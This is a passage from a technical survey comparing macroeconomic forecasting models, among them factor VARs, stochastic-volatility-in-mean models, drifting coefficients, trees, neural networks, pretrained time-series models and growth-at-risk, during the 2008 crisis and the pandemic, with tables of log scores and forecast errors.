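In the financial crisis, most factor models at first had lower log scores than the benchmark one quarter ahead. For most of the eight series, they overtook it within a few quarters, most clearly for interest rates, spreads and prices. Models with persistent factors and those with static factors ended up with similar log scores for prices, and one year ahead their scores differed little for any series. The factor models therefore forecast the onset of the crisis no better than the benchmark, but they adapted faster once it had begun.

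Early in the pandemic, static factors forecast prices better one quarter ahead, but persistent factors had higher log scores as inflation rose in 2021. One year ahead, persistent factors scored better than static ones for all three price indexes, while static factors usually did better for the federal funds rate and the spreads. Neither type had a clear advantage for earnings.

Better density forecasts did not always come with better point forecasts. In one-year-ahead forecasts of the two producer price indexes during the pandemic, every factor model had larger squared errors than the benchmark, even though persistent factors gave higher log scores than static ones.

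The model confidence sets cover all 20 series, but they use the whole period from 2000 to 2024, so they do not test the crises separately. The table shows the number of series for which each type of model remained in the 90 percent set based on log scores. Ranges cover the versions with and without leverage.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 19 | 18 |
| Persistent factors, no in-mean term | 19-20 | 17-18 |
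| Persistent factors, in-mean term | 19-20 | 17-18 |
| Static factors, no in-mean term | 19-20 | 20 |
| Static factors, in-mean term | 15-18 | 20 |

The procedure removed the benchmark for the three-month spread at both horizons and for housing starts one year ahead. But one year ahead it also removed all four persistent-factor models for the three-month spread and hourly earnings. Of the nine models, only the static one with leverage but no in-mean term remained for every series at both horizons.

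The claim about densities therefore has some support for interest rates, spreads and prices, though in 2008 the gains came only after initial losses. The tests show no general advantage over the benchmark for output and employment. This evidence gives a central bank interested mainly in the risk to GDP little reason to switch from the benchmark.

### What the in-mean term adds

The next table shows the percentage reduction in squared errors of one-quarter-ahead forecasts when Hiraki and colleagues added the in-mean term to their persistent-factor model without leverage. The two models differ only in that term, so the reduction measures its contribution.

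| Variable | Normal | 2008-2009 | 2020-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +2 | +10 | 0 |
| Payroll employment | −1 | +14 | −2 |
| Federal funds rate | +1 | +16 | +4 |
| Three-month Treasury spread | +4 | +12 | −3 |
| Corporate bond spread | −5 | −18 | −7 |
| Series with smaller errors, of 20 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

The in-mean term improved point forecasts most in the financial crisis, when uncertainty stayed high while output kept falling. In mid-2020, high uncertainty coincided with a record rebound, so lowering the growth forecast would have moved it in the wrong direction. Leverage alone reduced GDP forecast errors by 13 percent in 2008-2009, slightly more than the in-mean term did.

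Based on log scores, Hiraki and colleagues describe the in-mean term's gains before 2020 as modest and consider the term more important in the pandemic. In 2020-2021, the static model with both leverage and the in-mean term had the best one-quarter-ahead log scores for the federal funds rate and the three-month spread. After the pandemic, the persistent version of this model was among the best for short-term forecasts of such financial series.

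It is unclear how much of this comes from the in-mean term. Adding the term to the static model with leverage raised the pandemic gain in squared error only from 58.2 to 58.4 percent for the federal funds rate and from 86.4 to 86.5 percent for the three-month spread. Any improvement in the log scores therefore had little to do with average point accuracy. In tests over the whole period, the static models with the in-mean term dropped out of the one-quarter confidence set for GDP and consumption, while those without it remained.

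Hiraki and colleagues also tried letting the factors' volatility, rather than each variable's own, shift the forecast mean. The estimated effects were less certain, and the one-year point forecasts in the financial crisis were worse. They conclude that the response to uncertainty differs too much between variables for a common effect to capture it.

### Common volatility when the pandemic hit

Cross and colleagues published log scores for GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from models with different numbers of volatilities. The scores cover 1975-2019 and the five quarters from early 2020 to early 2021. The benchmark is a three-variable VAR with stochastic volatility and no in-mean term.

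The table gives one-quarter-ahead results. The log scores are summed and reported relative to the benchmark, so positive numbers are better. The middle column gives the root mean squared error for GDP in the pandemic divided by the benchmark's, so values below 1 are better.

| Model | GDP log score, 1975-2019 | GDP log score, pandemic | GDP error ratio, pandemic | Interest rate log score, 1975-2019 | Interest rate log score, pandemic |
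|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, in-mean | +3.0 | −7.3 | 0.95 | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| 20 variables, 20 volatilities, no in-mean | +18.8 | −7.4 | 0.95 | +7.8 | −2.9 |
| 20 variables, 20 volatilities, in-mean | +13.8 | −30.8 | 0.88 | +4.3 | −5.8 |
| 20 variables, 1 volatility, in-mean | +15.7 | −0.6 | 0.97 | −63.8 | +3.2 |
| 20 variables, 2 volatilities, in-mean | +10.7 | −4.5 | 1.03 | −45.1 | +2.3 |
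| 20 variables, 4 volatilities, in-mean | +15.6 | −128.8 | 1.03 | −10.8 | −4.2 |

The four-volatility model gives GDP, inflation and the interest rate a volatility each, and the other 17 variables share the fourth. Its GDP log scores, averaged over horizons from one quarter to three years, were the best of any model before the pandemic and the worst during it. At the one-quarter horizon, it lost eight times as much log score in five pandemic quarters as it had gained in the previous 45 years.

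The models with one or two volatilities forecast the interest rate poorly before 2020 but were among the best in the pandemic. Their advantage for GDP was larger one year ahead, where they beat the benchmark by 20 and 29 points while the four-volatility model trailed it by 87. Cross and colleagues suggest that volatilities moved together more than usual in 2020. A common volatility then widens the GDP density in response to surprises in other variables, which raises the forecast probability of an extreme outcome.

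That explanation is incomplete, because the benchmark also gives GDP its own volatility and did slightly better one quarter ahead than the common-volatility models. Cross and colleagues found that the GDP densities from their small models were too wide before the pandemic and that the extra width helped in 2020. The same thing happened in the financial crisis with the constant-variance DSGE model of Diebold and colleagues.

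The pandemic columns show that point accuracy is a poor substitute for a density score. The two-volatility and four-volatility models both had an error ratio of 1.03, but their log scores differed by 124 points. The large in-mean model with 20 volatilities had the best point forecasts of GDP and the second-worst log score.

The closest comparison for this model is the same model without the in-mean term. During the pandemic, adding the term lowered the root mean squared error for GDP by about 7 percent but worsened the log score by 23 points. Before the pandemic, it reduced the one-quarter log score by 5 points and raised the one-year score by about 3.

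In the published version, *Large stochastic volatility in mean VARs* (2023), Cross and colleagues describe large in-mean models as especially useful in the Great Recession and the pandemic. The running log scores in their earlier version support this for the start of the financial crisis, when the large in-mean models tended to forecast better than the others. For variables other than GDP, the advantage of most of these models shrank towards the end of the recession. Some versions with shared volatilities also had sudden losses during the crisis that lasted only a quarter or two, which they traced to inflation.

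For GDP in the pandemic, the number of volatilities mattered far more than the in-mean term. Cross and colleagues tested common volatility only in models with the in-mean term, so their results cannot show how well it would have done without that term. In Hartwig's comparison, common volatility without an in-mean term avoided most of the losses of a constant-variance model, which suggests the term was not essential.

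## Relationships that change: drifting coefficients, trees and neural networks

Stochastic volatility changes the size of a model's shocks but not how they spread. In the equation X(t) = B X(t−1) + C ε(t), it changes C but not the coefficients in B. A crisis may also change B. Tight credit, for example, could make a fall in output last longer than an equally large fall in ordinary times. Some models therefore let the coefficients change over time, while others drop the assumption that relationships are linear.

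### Larger shocks or longer-lasting ones

A short crisis provides little evidence about which of the two has changed. Suppose growth averages 2 percent, 0.3 of any deviation from that average normally carries over to the next quarter, and shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Growth starts at its average, then comes in at −2, −4, −4 and −1 percent over the next four quarters. The table compares three explanations of those four quarters. A higher log likelihood means a better fit.

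| Explanation | Carry-over | Shock size | Log likelihood | Forecast for next quarter | Chance of contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.3 | 2 | −13.7 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Larger shocks | 0.3 | 4 | −11.0 | 1.1 | 39% |
| Longer-lasting shocks | 0.8 | 2 | −10.0 | −0.4 | 58% |

The data favour longer-lasting shocks over larger ones by odds of less than 3 to 1. A forecaster who began with a moderate belief that coefficients are stable would still think larger shocks more likely and expect growth to resume.

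A model that allows only its coefficients or only its volatility to change can mistake a change in one for a change in the other. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Timothy Cogley, Thomas Sargent and Giorgio Primiceri showing that coefficients can appear to drift when a model ignores changes in volatility. They also describe a simulation in which Luca Benati and Paolo Surico changed only how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation. This changed both the coefficients and the shock variances in every equation of the estimated VAR.

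To separate changes in the size of shocks from changes in how the economy responds to them, researchers can trace a shock of fixed size through the model at different dates. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues did this for the credit spread, the gap between corporate and government bond yields. A typical credit shock was unusually large both around 1980 and in the Great Recession. When they set the shock to 1 percent at every date, growth still took longer to recover in the Great Recession, so the economy's response seems to have changed too.

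They also prove that, if the outside forces acting on an economy follow stable linear rules, the coefficients of a linear model drift only when the underlying relationships are curved. For example, if a credit spread of x lowers growth by 0.5x², one more point of spread lowers growth by about 1 point when the spread is 1 and about 4 points when it is 4. The estimated coefficient in a linear model would quadruple, although the rule never changed. This is an argument for trying to model the curve directly, with trees or neural networks.

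### Coefficients that follow random walks

In the usual drifting-coefficient VAR, which Antonello D'Agostino, Luca Gambetti and Domenico Giannone applied to forecasting in 2013, each coefficient follows a random walk:

b(t) = b(t−1) + η(t)

If η has a standard deviation of 0.02, the coefficient typically changes by about 0.02 in a quarter and 0.13 over ten years. A jump from 0.3 to 0.8 in one quarter would be a 25-standard-deviation event. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio, 2024) describes models with drifting coefficients as well suited to gradual change but possibly not to sudden breaks.

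The estimate can still jump after an extreme quarter, because the forecaster is never certain of the current coefficient. The update is

change in b = P x e / (P x² + σ²)

where P is the variance of the current estimate, x last quarter's deviation from average growth, e the forecast error and σ the standard deviation of the shock. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and growth goes from 35 points below average to 36 points above it, as in mid-2020. If the model assumes a σ of 2, the coefficient falls to −0.70, and the next forecast is for growth 25 points below average. If the model also lets volatility rise and estimates a σ of 20, the coefficient falls only to 0.26, and the forecast is 9 points above average. Drifting coefficients therefore need drifting volatility alongside them to get through a quarter like that.

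According to Cubadda and colleagues, small VARs with drifting coefficients, including that of D'Agostino and his co-authors, have consistently outperformed constant-variance models. But many of these VARs also let the variances drift, so it is hard to know which feature improved the forecasts. In Clark and Ravazzolo's US results, described earlier, adding drifting coefficients to stochastic volatility improved only the interest rate forecasts one quarter ahead.

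One possible reason is the number of coefficients. In the four-variable model of Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues, 46 parameters drift when the model uses two lags and 94 when it uses five. They argue that a few common forces should drive all of them, and replace the separate random walks with

θ(t) = θ₀ + λ f(t) + ω(t)

where θ holds all the drifting parameters, f a few common factors, λ the response of each parameter to the factors, and ω the remaining variation. In one version the same factors drive everything. In another, the coefficients, the links between shocks and the volatilities each have their own.

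They tested these models on US growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and a credit spread from 1980 to mid-2013, against a benchmark with separate random walks. Common factors generally improved the CRPS, most clearly for growth and the credit spread and at horizons of one to two years, where the benchmark's densities tended to be too wide. With five lags, the version with grouped factors gave mixed results.

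Coverage of the 68 percent intervals was close to 68 percent on average for all the models, though too high for growth and inflation a year or more ahead. The factor models achieved similar coverage with shorter intervals, by up to 20 percent for growth. Christoffersen's tests still rejected many of the forecasts of growth and interest rates, especially two years ahead.

These scores show that restricting the drift helps, but not whether coefficients should drift at all. They are averages over 134 quarters, only eight of which fall in 2008-2009, and the sample ends long before the pandemic.

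Cubadda and colleagues restrict the drift differently, by summarizing 25 US series in a few indexes and letting only the effects of those indexes drift. To cope with sudden breaks, their procedure can switch each quarter to whichever version of the model has recently forecast best. They describe its point and density forecasts of growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1972 to mid-2023 as very promising. That period includes both crises, but we can't infer from a good average over half a century how well the procedure forecast in either one.

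### Switching regimes and matching past episodes

A regime-switching model can change all its coefficients at once. It has a few regimes, each with its own coefficients and shock sizes, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Suppose the normal regime has a carry-over of 0.3 and shocks of 2 points, while the crisis regime has a carry-over of 0.8 and shocks of 4. The chance of entering a crisis is 2 percent a quarter, and the chance of remaining in one is 80 percent. If growth falls from its average to 6 points below it, the probability of being in the crisis regime rises from 2 to 23 percent. If growth is 7 points below average in the next quarter, the probability rises to 76 percent. A carry-over that follows a random walk could take decades to move from 0.3 to 0.8.

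The crisis regime can only resemble crises already in the data. With a carry-over of 0.8, growth 35 points below average leads to a forecast of 28 points below average, which in 2020 came just before the rebound. Cubadda and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Joshua Chan and Eric Eisenstat in which VARs with stochastic volatility gave better forecasts than regime-switching VARs.

Pablo Guerrón-Quintana and Molin Zhong proposed a method that searches the past for stretches of data that resemble the latest ones and bases the forecast on what happened next. It needs no regimes. Suppose growth was −2 and then −4 percent in the last two quarters, and the closest earlier pairs were −3 then −4 percent and −1 then −5 percent. If growth in the following quarter was −1 percent after the first pair and −3 percent after the second, the forecast is the average of the two, −2 percent.

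Matching suits a crisis that unfolds like earlier ones, as the financial crisis partly did. But no earlier postwar quarter had a fall in US output close to the one in mid-2020. A handful of matches also provides little information about the tails of a density. The two in this example would support only a rough guess at its width.

### Regression trees

A regression tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort past observations into groups, then forecasts the average outcome of the group that the latest data fall into. An extreme observation therefore does not affect every forecast.

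Consider a hypothetical sample with 40 ordinary quarters. In half of them, growth was 2 points below average and then 0.6 points below in the next quarter, and in the other half it was above average by the same amounts. The sample also has one quarter like mid-2020, with growth 35 points below average followed by growth 36 points above it. A tree can first split off quarters with growth more than 10 points below average, which puts the extreme quarter in a group of its own, and then split the rest by whether growth was above or below average. The table shows the resulting forecasts, all as deviations from average growth.

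| Growth last quarter | Linear, ordinary quarters only | Linear, all quarters | Tree, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| +2 | +0.6 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| −8 | −2.4 | +7.1 | −0.6 |
| −35 | −10.5 | +30.6 | +36 |

One observation reverses the sign of the linear regression's forecasts in ordinary times but does not change the tree's. However, the tree cannot extend a trend beyond the groups it has formed, so after a fall of 8 points, as in a severe recession, it forecasts the same mild weakness as after a fall of 2. After another collapse, it would predict a boom based on a single case.

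Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) soften these effects by adding up many small trees, with a prior that keeps each tree's contribution small. Florian Huber and co-authors used BART in a VAR that combines monthly and quarterly data to estimate current conditions during the pandemic. Todd Clark and co-authors used it to forecast tail risks. Huber and Koop note that the tail-risk model also uses trees for the variance, so the width of the density can change abruptly along with its centre.

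Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, cite both studies as evidence that nonlinear models sometimes help. They also compared BART's point forecasts of 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019 with those of a simple model that uses only each variable's latest value. For the median series, however, BART's root mean squared error was about 2 percent higher, both one month and one year ahead. For interest and exchange rates, it was about 20 percent higher at horizons of three months or more.

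They had already improved BART by letting each variable depend linearly on its own past values. A version that used only trees did much worse, as one would expect from a method that cannot extrapolate trends. But they tested BART on point forecasts in a period that excluded the pandemic, so its main attraction, resistance to extreme values, hardly mattered.

### Shocks with a flexible distribution

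The flexible BVARs of Huber and Koop keep the coefficients fixed and let the data determine the shape of the shock distribution. Part of each quarter's shock comes from one of several normal distributions, or clusters:

density of the common part = Σ η(j) × N(μ(j), Σ(j))

where η(j) is the probability of cluster j, and μ(j) and Σ(j) are its mean and covariance matrix. The other part has stochastic volatility. The total variance can therefore jump when the cluster changes and also drift slowly, much as in a model with outlier states. Because the covariances differ between clusters, the links between variables within a quarter can change suddenly too.

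A seven-variable version without stochastic volatility, fitted to US data from 1960 to early 2022, almost certainly needed four clusters. One calm cluster covers most quarters. A more volatile one appears in the early 1970s, around 1980, in the financial crisis and to some extent in the pandemic. The other two appear only in the pandemic, so a forecaster at the end of 2019 would have had no data on them, though they would have had data on the cluster that mattered in 2008.

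The next table shows how much the mixture changed the average log score in models with stochastic volatility, relative to a model of the same size with normal shocks. The averages cover 1977 to early 2022, and positive numbers mean the mixture scored better.

| Variables in the model | Growth, one quarter | Unemployment, one quarter | Inflation, one quarter | Growth, one year | Unemployment, one year | Inflation, one year |
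|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.46 | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 7 | −0.24 | +1.24 | +0.04 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.06 |
| 28 | −0.19 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.36 | +0.12 |

Huber and Koop conclude that the mixture almost always improves the forecasts. That holds for unemployment, but the mixture lowered the log score of one-quarter-ahead growth forecasts at every model size.

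The large gain for unemployment depends on the choice of score. In the seven-variable model, the one-quarter-ahead gain totals about 225 points over the whole period. Yet the mixture worsened the quantile score by about 56 percent at the 10 percent level and by 15 percent at the 90 percent level, which is the high-unemployment tail. Both results would follow if the mixture's densities were too wide in most quarters but avoided an enormous loss in one or two. This explanation is plausible because Huber and Koop trace most of the joint gains to the two crises.

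A flexible distribution can also make the coefficient estimates more accurate. In simulations with five variables, constant variance and fat-tailed shocks, the mixture reduced the average error in the coefficients from 1.93 to 1.19. When the shocks were normal, both models had an error of 1.58, so the extra flexibility did not reduce accuracy. With 20 variables, the gain from the mixture nearly disappeared, possibly because the additional predictors account for some of the extreme movements.

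Huber and Marcellino (2023), in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs*, keep the ordinary linear model but give all the data less weight relative to the prior. They raise the likelihood to the power

ζ = α / (α + T)

where T is the number of observations and α is smaller when the forecaster trusts the model less. With 240 observations and an α of 240, the data count as if there were only 120. This improved point and density forecasts of US unemployment, inflation and interest rates, mostly in small models and generally by more when the evaluation included the pandemic. The method discounts calm months as heavily as extreme ones, so it is a general precaution against a wrong model rather than a treatment for outliers.

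### Neural networks and the first half of 2020

A neural network can approximate almost any curve, but it needs data to find the right one. Daily stock returns provide far more than quarterly GDP does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, used a small network to learn both the distribution of daily returns and how volatility should respond to a surprise. In their models

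log variance tomorrow = ω + α s + β × log variance today

where s depends on z, today's surprise in standard deviations. With normal shocks, s is ½(z² − 1), so volatility reacts very strongly to extreme days. With Student-t shocks, s has an upper limit. Using their estimates for the FTSE index and starting from average volatility, a surprise of 6 standard deviations makes the next day's typical movement 3.3 times as large under the normal model and 1.5 times under the Student-t. The network estimates the response from the data. For the FTSE, it grew roughly in proportion to large surprises, with no upper limit.

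They compared four neural versions with the normal and Student-t models on eight stock indices. Two-step versions learn the distribution first, then keep it fixed while estimating volatility. One-step versions also start by learning the distribution, but then adjust it and volatility together. Each type was trained with either a short or a long first stage. They re-estimated every model daily on a rolling window of about 4,000 days and scored one-day-ahead forecasts from January 2020 to May 2026.

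From January to June 2020, the one-step version with short training had the best average log score for all eight indices. Over the full period, it led only for the FTSE. For the other seven, the table shows which model led over the full period, by how much, and how far it trailed in early 2020.

| Index | Best model, full period | Lead over the early-2020 winner, full period | Deficit, January-June 2020 |
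|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | One-step, long training | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Dow Jones | Two-step, long training | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| DAX | Two-step, long training | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | Two-step, long training | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| All Ordinaries | One-step, long training | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Nikkei 225 | One-step, long training | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Hang Seng | Student-t | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The leading model changes in the same way across markets, but the differences are tiny. For early 2020, the 75 percent model confidence set contained three of the neural versions in every market. In some markets, the choice of tail mattered more than the training schedule. For the S&P 500 in early 2020, the best neural version beat the normal model by 0.092 points a day, and the Student-t alone accounted for 0.079 of those points. But for the Australian and Japanese indices, the Student-t did no better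 than the normal model.

The ranking also changed with the score. In early 2020, the two-step version with short training had the best joint score for two measures of large losses in all eight markets. Over the full period, however, the confidence sets based on the log score excluded it in every market. A model can therefore describe the worst few percent of days well and the rest of the distribution poorly.

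These results are hard to apply to macroeconomics. The early-2020 comparison has about 120 observations per market, while a quarterly GDP model would have two for the same period, and each model could learn from the first turbulent days before forecasting the next ones. The estimation data also included the financial crisis. Even with about 3,000 days of training data, a network with 97 parameters did better in validation than one with 1,153. A few hundred quarters of data would support only a much smaller network.

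### Pretrained models and hindsight

Pretrained time-series models avoid the shortage of macroeconomic data by learning from large collections of other series, such as energy use, traffic and sales. Once the developers have trained a model, a forecaster can give it the history of a variable and get a forecast without estimating anything. The extreme months of 2020 therefore affect the starting point of a forecast but not the model's parameters, as was also the case when Schorfheide and Song ended their estimation sample before the pandemic.

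Carriero and colleagues tested six such models on the 120 monthly series. Only Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos were competitive with the simple one-variable model. The table divides each model's root mean squared error for 1985-2019 by that of the one-variable model, so a ratio below 1 means a smaller error. "Worst" is the series with the highest ratio.

| Model | Median, one month | Worst, one month | Median, one year | Worst, one year |
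|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| BART | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.91 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| TimesFM | 1.01 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Chronos | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

The newer Chronos-2 had the lowest median error of these models at both horizons. TimesFM and the neural network trained on each series alone had errors close to the simple model's for the median series but occasionally failed badly. Using TimesFM only to predict the BVAR's remaining errors reduced its worst one-month ratio from 1.48 to 1.15.

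From 2020 to 2022, every type of model became less accurate, and all struggled to beat the simple one, even though Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts made from March to June 2020. Moirai and Chronos did about as well as the BVAR and the factor model, which sometimes made large errors in the second half of 2020. Carriero and colleagues see this as a sign that pretrained models may adapt better to structural breaks. A simpler explanation may be that their BVAR had constant variance and its later estimates still used the spring data, even though the evaluation excluded the forecasts made in those months.

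A larger problem is that the pretrained models may have been trained on the outcomes they were used to forecast. Their training data extend past the forecast dates and in several cases include many of the same US series. TimesFM did best on housing series one year ahead, where its median error was 45 percent below the simple model's, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007-2009. A model trained in the 2020s could have learned about that collapse from the housing data themselves or from other series that fell at the same time.

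Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the pretrained models on earlier data, so they gave the BVAR and the factor model a similar advantage. They estimated both on data up to the end of 2022 and then "forecast" 1985-2019 again. Both improved greatly, beating the simple model for most series and outperforming the pretrained models. Estimating the parameters with later data was enough on its own to change the ranking.

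They measured only point forecasts and left densities to later research. Hindsight could distort density scores far more. In the earlier scoring example, a weight of 0.1 percent on a wider distribution raised the log score for growth of −30 percent by more than 110 points. A forecaster would need to know only that such a quarter can happen to include that weight. Training a model on data from 2020 gives it this information, even if the data exclude the series it is forecasting. Its density forecasts for the pandemic or for 2008 therefore cannot show how it would have performed at the time. Only outcomes from after its training data end can fairly test the tails of its forecasts.

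## Financial conditions and the risk of a downturn

Most of the models described so far detect a crisis from economic data, which arrive after output has begun to fall. Credit spreads and stock prices are available daily and reflect investors' expectations. After 2008, many researchers therefore tested whether financial data could help predict the risk of a bad outcome, even when the data were of little use in predicting the most likely outcome.

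The best-known method is growth-at-risk, from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019). The term usually refers to the 5 percent quantile of the forecast density, the rate that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published such estimates for global growth since 2017, according to *Predictive Density Aggregation* (Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues, 2020).

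### How growth-at-risk works

An ordinary regression predicts the mean of future growth. A quantile regression predicts one quantile, and each quantile has its own coefficients:

q(τ) = a(τ) + b(τ) × current growth + c(τ) × financial conditions

where q(τ) is the growth rate that has probability τ of not being exceeded. The coefficients minimize the sum of the quantile scores described earlier. For financial conditions, Adrian and colleagues used an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that combines 105 measures from money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. Zero means average conditions, and positive values mean that credit is tighter than usual.

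The table shows an example forecast with invented coefficients. Current growth is 2 percent and its coefficient is 0.2 at every quantile, so it adds 0.4 percentage points to each quantile of the forecast.

| Quantile | Constant | Coefficient on the index | Forecast, index at 0 | Forecast, index at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.20 | −2.50 | −0.8 | −5.8 |
| 25% | 0.75 | −1.75 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 2.10 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
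| 75% | 3.45 | −0.75 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 5.40 | 0.00 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Tighter credit lowers growth-at-risk by 5 points and the median by 2.5, but leaves the 95 percent quantile unchanged. Adrian and colleagues found this pattern in US data. Financial conditions strongly affected the lower quantiles and barely affected the upper ones, whereas current growth affected all quantiles about equally.

The second step fits a smooth curve through these quantiles to produce a full density. Adrian and colleagues used a skewed t-distribution, whose four parameters set its location, its width, the fatness of its tails and how far it leans to one side. They chose the parameters each quarter to match the 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles.

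In the example, the tight-credit density raises the log score by 7.0 points if growth is −6 percent and lowers it by 0.8 points if growth is 2.5 percent. The gain from one correct warning therefore offsets the losses from about eight false alarms.

### The original out-of-sample test

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in the working-paper version of *Vulnerable Growth*, made forecasts for 1993-2015, re-estimating their model each quarter on data from 1973 onward. They compared this model, which included financial conditions, with a version that used only current growth. The model with financial conditions often gave a higher density to the outcome and rarely a lower one. Its lower quantiles were well calibrated, although the centre of its density was not. The quantiles from the quarterly estimates were almost identical to those estimated on the full sample, even though the early samples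 contained no crisis like that of 2008.

In a 2018 summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they concluded that the method would have produced "well calibrated and sharp probabilistic forecasts" in real time. The test used revised data, so it did not quite show that. The index is a particular concern because it measures each series relative to its average and typical variation over the whole sample. Its value for 2007 therefore partly reflects what happened in 2008.

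Another problem is that the samples contain few bad quarters. The first estimation sample had 80 quarters, so only about four lay below the fitted 5 percent quantile. By 2015 there were only about nine, several of them from the same recession. Caselli and colleagues raise this objection to the IMF's estimates for global growth, which rely on shorter series.

### A skewed density or a shifting symmetric one

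The quantiles in the example come from two normal distributions, so neither distribution is skewed, even though the quantiles seem to suggest it. When the index rises from 0 to 2, the mean falls from 2.5 to 0 and the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3.5. The upper quantile stays about the same because the lower mean offsets the wider spread, but both changes reduce the lower quantile.

Adrian and colleagues reproduced their main result in the same way, with a model in which the shocks are normal:

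growth(t+1) = γ₀ + γ₁ x(t) + σ(t) ε(t+1)

log σ(t)² = δ₀ + δ₁ x(t)

where x holds current growth and financial conditions. When credit tightens, the mean falls and the variance rises, which gives a volatile lower tail and a stable upper one. This simpler model had somewhat lower out-of-sample scores than the quantile method. Even in the quantile version, most of the movement came from the location and width of the density, and the parameters for skewness and tail fatness were fairly stable.

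Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino have argued that a BVAR with stochastic volatility (SV) can produce a similar pattern without any financial data. Suppose growth averages 2 percent, 0.3 of any deviation from that average carries over to the next quarter, and shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After an average quarter, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles of the forecast for the next quarter are −1.3 and 5.3 percent. If growth then falls to −4 percent and the model's volatility estimate rises to 3, the quantiles become −4.7 and 5.1 percent. The lower quantile falls by 3.4 points, while the upper falls by only 0.2.

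If growth had jumped to 8 percent instead, the quantiles would have been −1.1 and 8.7, and only the upper tail would have moved. The SV model therefore matches growth-at-risk only when large surprises are mostly bad, as they were in 2008 but not in the third quarter of 2020. It also responds only after a bad quarter appears in the data, while a financial index could in principle react sooner. Adrian and colleagues suggested letting financial conditions drive the volatility in a BVAR, which would combine the two approaches.

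Some evidence suggests that skewness itself changes. In *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella let it vary over time and find that US densities lean toward bad outcomes before and during recessions, often after financial conditions have worsened. They report that their point, density and tail forecasts improve on standard benchmarks. In the UK comparison described earlier, letting skewness change improved growth forecasts only in the calm years, though that was a weak test of downside risk.

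Estimates of skewness also differ in sign. Caselli and colleagues, who did not use quantile regressions, found that their density for global growth was skewed upward after the collapse of 2008-2009, because a rebound had become more likely than a further fall. With so few crises in the data, there is much stronger evidence that the mean and width of the density shift than that its skewness does.

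### What financial data add to activity data

Financial conditions and the real economy tend to worsen together, so Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, asked what financial data add once a forecaster has the monthly figures on production, employment and spending. They summarized a large set of US series in a "global" factor common to all of them and a "financial" factor containing only what was specific to financial markets. They then applied the quantile method to forecasts from 1984 to 2019, with and without the financial factor.

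The two versions had almost the same scores one quarter ahead. One year ahead, including the financial factor improved the scores very slightly, but not throughout the sample. Neither version predicted the Great Recession. For the first quarter of 2008, both gave a low probability to the actual growth rate, and their densities widened only after financial stress jumped in the fourth quarter.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues repeated the test for 2005-2019, adding each series on its usual release date. The average density assigned to the outcome was roughly 0.15 to 0.17 with or without financial data. One reason is that some economic data arrive almost as early as financial data. Surveys of purchasing managers entered the model one day after the month ended, the same day as month-end stock prices and spreads. Employment followed after 5 days and industrial production after 16.

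They also looked for useful predictors in 13 advanced economies, this time within the sample. Stock prices helped predict average growth in seven of them, and the gap between long and short interest rates helped predict volatility in seven. But no financial variable was important in more than a few countries once they considered the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance. No variable reliably predicted skewness, which they could estimate for 11 countries. On average over time, growth was skewed toward bad outcomes in five of those countries, including the United States, and toward good outcomes in the other six.

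In a comment published with the paper, Mark Gertler accepted these results but questioned how much they imply. By construction, the financial factor excludes everything that financial markets and the real economy have in common. If a credit crunch and a fall in output reinforce each other within the same quarter, the global factor captures that effect. The test is therefore useful for judging whether financial conditions give early warning of a downturn, but it does not measure how much damage a credit crunch does. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the thirteen-country data also lack corporate bond spreads.

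Gertler added that a single index mixes indicators with different timing. In historical data, credit starts to grow quickly about three years before a typical financial crisis, while spreads rise only about a year before. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl similarly find, in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, that spreads give limited advance information, but that the debt of households and firms gives an earlier signal about the lower tail.

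Credit booms give an earlier signal than spreads, but it may be too weak to use. Gertler cites figures showing that a crisis followed 4.9 percent of credit booms, compared with 2.8 percent of other periods. Raising the forecast probability of a crisis from 2.8 to 4.9 percent improves the log score by only about 0.56 points if a crisis occurs. Spreads are more reliable, but they give little advance warning and mainly help to predict the mean.

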